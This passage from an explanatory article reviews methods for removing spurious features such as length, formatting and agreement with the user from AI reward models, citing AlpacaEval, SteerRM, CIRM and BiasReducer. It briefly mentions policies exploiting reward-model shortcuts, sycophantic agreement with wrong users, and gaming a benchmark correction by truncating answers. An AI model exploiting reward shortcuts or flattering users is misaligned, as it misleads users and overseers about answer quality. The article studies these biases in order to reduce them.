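In every row, removing the feature entirely is worse than not correcting for it, while the right partial correction would restore a perfect ranking. Finding the right amount of correction requires measuring padding separately from information, which a word count can't do. PRISM's correlation penalty has the same problem with any partly genuine feature on its list.

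Agreement with the user is a milder case. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and the right reward gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If every question has one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, the agreeing answers average 0.8 points and the others 0.2. Removing the correlation means subtracting 0.6 points from every answer that agrees. The correct answer still scores higher, but by only 0.4 points when the user is right and by 1.6 when the user is wrong. A noisy reward model would then make more mistakes when users are right.

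### Whether a single feature should predict the label

Language researchers had a similar dispute about text classifiers. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no simple feature should predict the label on its own. With two labels, this means

P(label | feature) = 0.5 for every feature

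They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems and treat any departure from it as an artifact of the data, even for the word "amazing" in a film review. A competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so the sentiment depends on how the words combine.

Their model of how artifacts arise assumes that someone building a dataset draws examples from an unbiased source but, with probability r, rejects any that pair a feature with an unexpected label. The feature then appears with the expected label 1/(2 − r) of the time, or 55.6% if r is 0.2. More data doesn't reduce this imbalance, but makes it easier to detect. A rate of 55.6% could easily be chance after 100 occurrences of the feature, but after 10,000 it is about 11 standard errors from 50%.

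Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The suspicious words included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to". A model trained on the data assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most suspicious words than for the least suspicious ones.

In preference data, this standard would count length as an artifact whenever longer responses won more than half the time, even if they won only because they were more informative. But Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for classifying real reviews accurately. They object to it when the goal is to test whether a machine understands language. A reward model's job is closer to accurate classification, although a policy can exploit a shortcut that works well on ordinary responses.

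Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with the example sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" are more common in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only "pizza" is spurious by the causal test described earlier, whereas both words are spurious by the competency standard.

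The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose half the positive reviews use phrases like "wasn't disappointing" and half the negative ones use phrases like "wasn't great". With the right balance, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label alone, so the data pass the competency test, but removing the negation still reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that researchers should look for features that predict the label without affecting it, and that finding them requires knowledge of the task.

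The causal test gives different answers for length depending on how length is changed. Adding padding shouldn't change which response is better, but removing information should. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient, while "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient.

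Length is probably a partly genuine feature. Cutting a full explanation to one sentence often makes it worse, but adding words to a bad answer seldom makes it good.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of erasing each kind of feature from a language model's internal representation. The task was again to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing an irrelevant feature, a planted "!!", had little effect on accuracy. Erasing the word overlap between the sentences greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, because the model needed overlap in combination with other features. Balancing the data so that overlap no longer predicted the label didn't make performance equal. Models trained only on sentences with high overlap did poorly on those with low overlap.

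This is good evidence against treating every suspect feature alike, though it comes from classifiers. Erasing length from a reward model might similarly damage its ability to judge whether an answer is complete.

### Comparing answers as if they had the same length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, the benchmark used in several of the experiments above, takes a different approach. The original version uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. This is a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of changing one thing (the model) while holding fixed something it influences (length).

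They estimate it in two steps:

1. Fit a formula to the judge's verdicts: P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term). Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ measures how much length matters. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others.
2. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rate over all the instructions.

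Asking the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its uncorrected win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. With the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show whether the voters' own preference for length was genuine.

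The correction also removes some of the credit for information that takes words to convey. Suppose a perfect judge scores only information, and information and padding vary as in the earlier example. Each extra unit of length comes with half a unit of information on average, so a linear version of the regression attributes 0.5 points per unit to length. If a model's answers contain one more unit of information than the baseline's and the same amount of padding, the correction reduces its lead from 1 point to 0.5. If they contain one more unit of padding and the same amount of information, the model falls 0.5 points behind, even though padding did not affect the judge's score.

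The estimate also requires some overlap in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so the controlled win rate may be inaccurate for a model whose answers are always much longer. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers.

Developers could exploit the correction by truncating their model's bad answers, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on φ to discourage this.

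### How much of each preference is genuine

The best evidence on length comes from the study of legal documents. In the original comparisons, the higher-quality document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The earlier estimate that about two-thirds of the better document's advantage is associated with length implies that the better document would win 57% of comparisons at equal length. But that estimate doesn't separate bias toward length from credit for useful analysis, so anywhere from none to all of the length effect could be genuine.

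*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tries to separate the amount of information in a response from qualities such as relevance and logic. It measures information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Language-model judges preferred detailed responses to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. This supports the view that length is often a proxy for content, but unpredictable text isn't always useful, and the judges may themselves have been biased towards length.

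An experiment with BiasReducer, which edits a reward model to weaken named biases, suggests the opposite. Liu and colleagues trained one policy on the original reward model and another on the edited one.

| Policy | Average words, original reward | Average words, edited reward | Quality out of 10, original reward | Quality out of 10, edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 331 | 285 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
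| Llama-3.2-3B | 318 | 291 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

Quality did not meaningfully fall as the answers got shorter, so much of the extra length was probably padding. But the experiment used only 100 test prompts, the edits also affected other features, and the judge was a language model instructed not to reward length for its own sake.

Evidence on formatting is more indirect. Tests such as RM-Bench treat formatting as irrelevant by design, and the test of human votes described earlier includes only cases where style and preference conflict. Neither kind of test shows how often formatting helps readers.

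Even less is known about agreement, because most tests focus on users who are wrong. Liu and colleagues report that sycophancy fell from 8% to 4% of responses for one policy and from 11% to 3% for the other. Their judge counted agreement as sycophancy only when the user's view was wrong or unsupported. They didn't measure whether the policies also became less likely to agree with users who were right.

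### What recent editing methods remove

Three methods from 2026 edit a trained reward model to remove named features. They differ in how they decide how much to remove.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's internal state using a few active features from a large dictionary. The method compares 500 formatted answers with plain versions that have the same words, finds the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to formatting, and sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

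Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard comparisons, where style favors the wrong answer, and fell by 5.1 points on the Easy ones. The Normal comparisons measure ordinary accuracy better because both answers have the same style. Accuracy on these fell for all six models, by 1.0 point on average.

Removing features did much more harm when the researchers found them in one reward model and removed them from another, called Tulu. Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may have used the same features to judge clarity or structure. The drop on Normal supports this, because losing a bias towards formatting shouldn't lower accuracy when both answers have the same formatting.

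*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* presents the second method, CIRM. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. It then fixes those neurons at their median values, so they can't contribute to the difference between two scores. This applies the idea of a controlled direct effect inside the reward model.

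CIRM caused no loss on Normal comparisons for either reward model tested, but it also removed little. Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points for one model and fell by 0.8 for the other. When the second model labeled new data, it preferred the longer response 63.4% of the time, compared with 63.2% before the edit. A rival method that subtracts an estimated effect of length overcorrected the same model, raising Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but cutting Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%, which suggests that the model had started to favor plain answers.

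BiasReducer changes w, the weights that turn the reward model's internal representation into a score. For each attribute, it finds the direction C in which that representation varies with the attribute, and replaces w with

w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Here w·C and C·C are dot products. Setting λ to 1 removes the score's linear correlation with the attribute as BiasReducer measures it, as the full correction did in the length example. A smaller λ leaves some correlation, and a larger one reverses its sign. Liu and colleagues consider 12 values between 0.125 and 2 and choose the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 points.

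This rule removes as much as the accuracy budget allows, whether or not that much is spurious. It could remove or even reverse a genuine preference without exceeding the budget if that preference decides only 1% of comparisons. In one test, the chosen λ for length was 1.5, which goes beyond removing the correlation.

For a new dataset, BiasReducer prioritizes editing the attributes that vary most with the reward and change the scores most when edited. But if longer legal memos contained better analysis, a good reward model's scores would also vary strongly with length, making length a likely target for removal. The method raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests that focus on superficial biases.

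| Method | What sets the amount removed | Whether it adapts to new data | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | A fixed number of features (ten) | No | Down 1.0 point on average on same-style comparisons |
| CIRM | A search using 500 benchmark comparisons | No | Up 0.4 points for one model, unchanged for the other |
| BiasReducer | A limit on lost accuracy in the original data | It chooses attributes for each dataset, and may weaken edits when combining them | May fall by up to 2 points on the original validation data |

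### Finding the right amount

Developers need to vary information and padding separately to decide how much of a length preference to remove. They could write two longer versions of a short legal memo, one with an added relevant argument and the other with the same number of words of repetition. If the argument raises the reward by 1 point and the repetition raises it by 0.5, subtracting 0.5 points for that many words leaves a 0.5-point reward for the argument and none for the repetition. If both raise it by the same amount, no correction based on length can separate them, and the reward model needs new training data.

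A similar test could help interpret the lawyers' choices. One group of lawyers could cross out sentences in the longer documents that add nothing, and another could compare the trimmed versions with the originals. If the second group still preferred the originals, padding would explain part of the preference for length. If they had no preference, the original preference for length would be more likely to reflect content. The first group would still have to decide what counts as padding, which is the earlier problem of whether people want what sways them.

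Researchers could test whether formatting helps readers find information faster or make fewer mistakes than they would with a plain answer. To test how a reward model treats agreement with the user, they could write two versions of the same question, one where the user states the right answer and one where the user states a wrong answer. A good reward model should favor the correct response by about the same margin in both versions.

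The results would probably vary by type of prompt. Suppose the reward model's weight on padding is 0.8 for casual questions and 0.2 for legal memos, with information and padding varying as before. Subtracting 0.5 × L from every reward would raise the reward's correlation with information from 0.78 to 0.86 on casual questions, but lower it from 0.98 to 0.86 on memos. Padding would still raise the scores of casual answers, while a memo with useful analysis could score below a thinner one because it also contained more padding.
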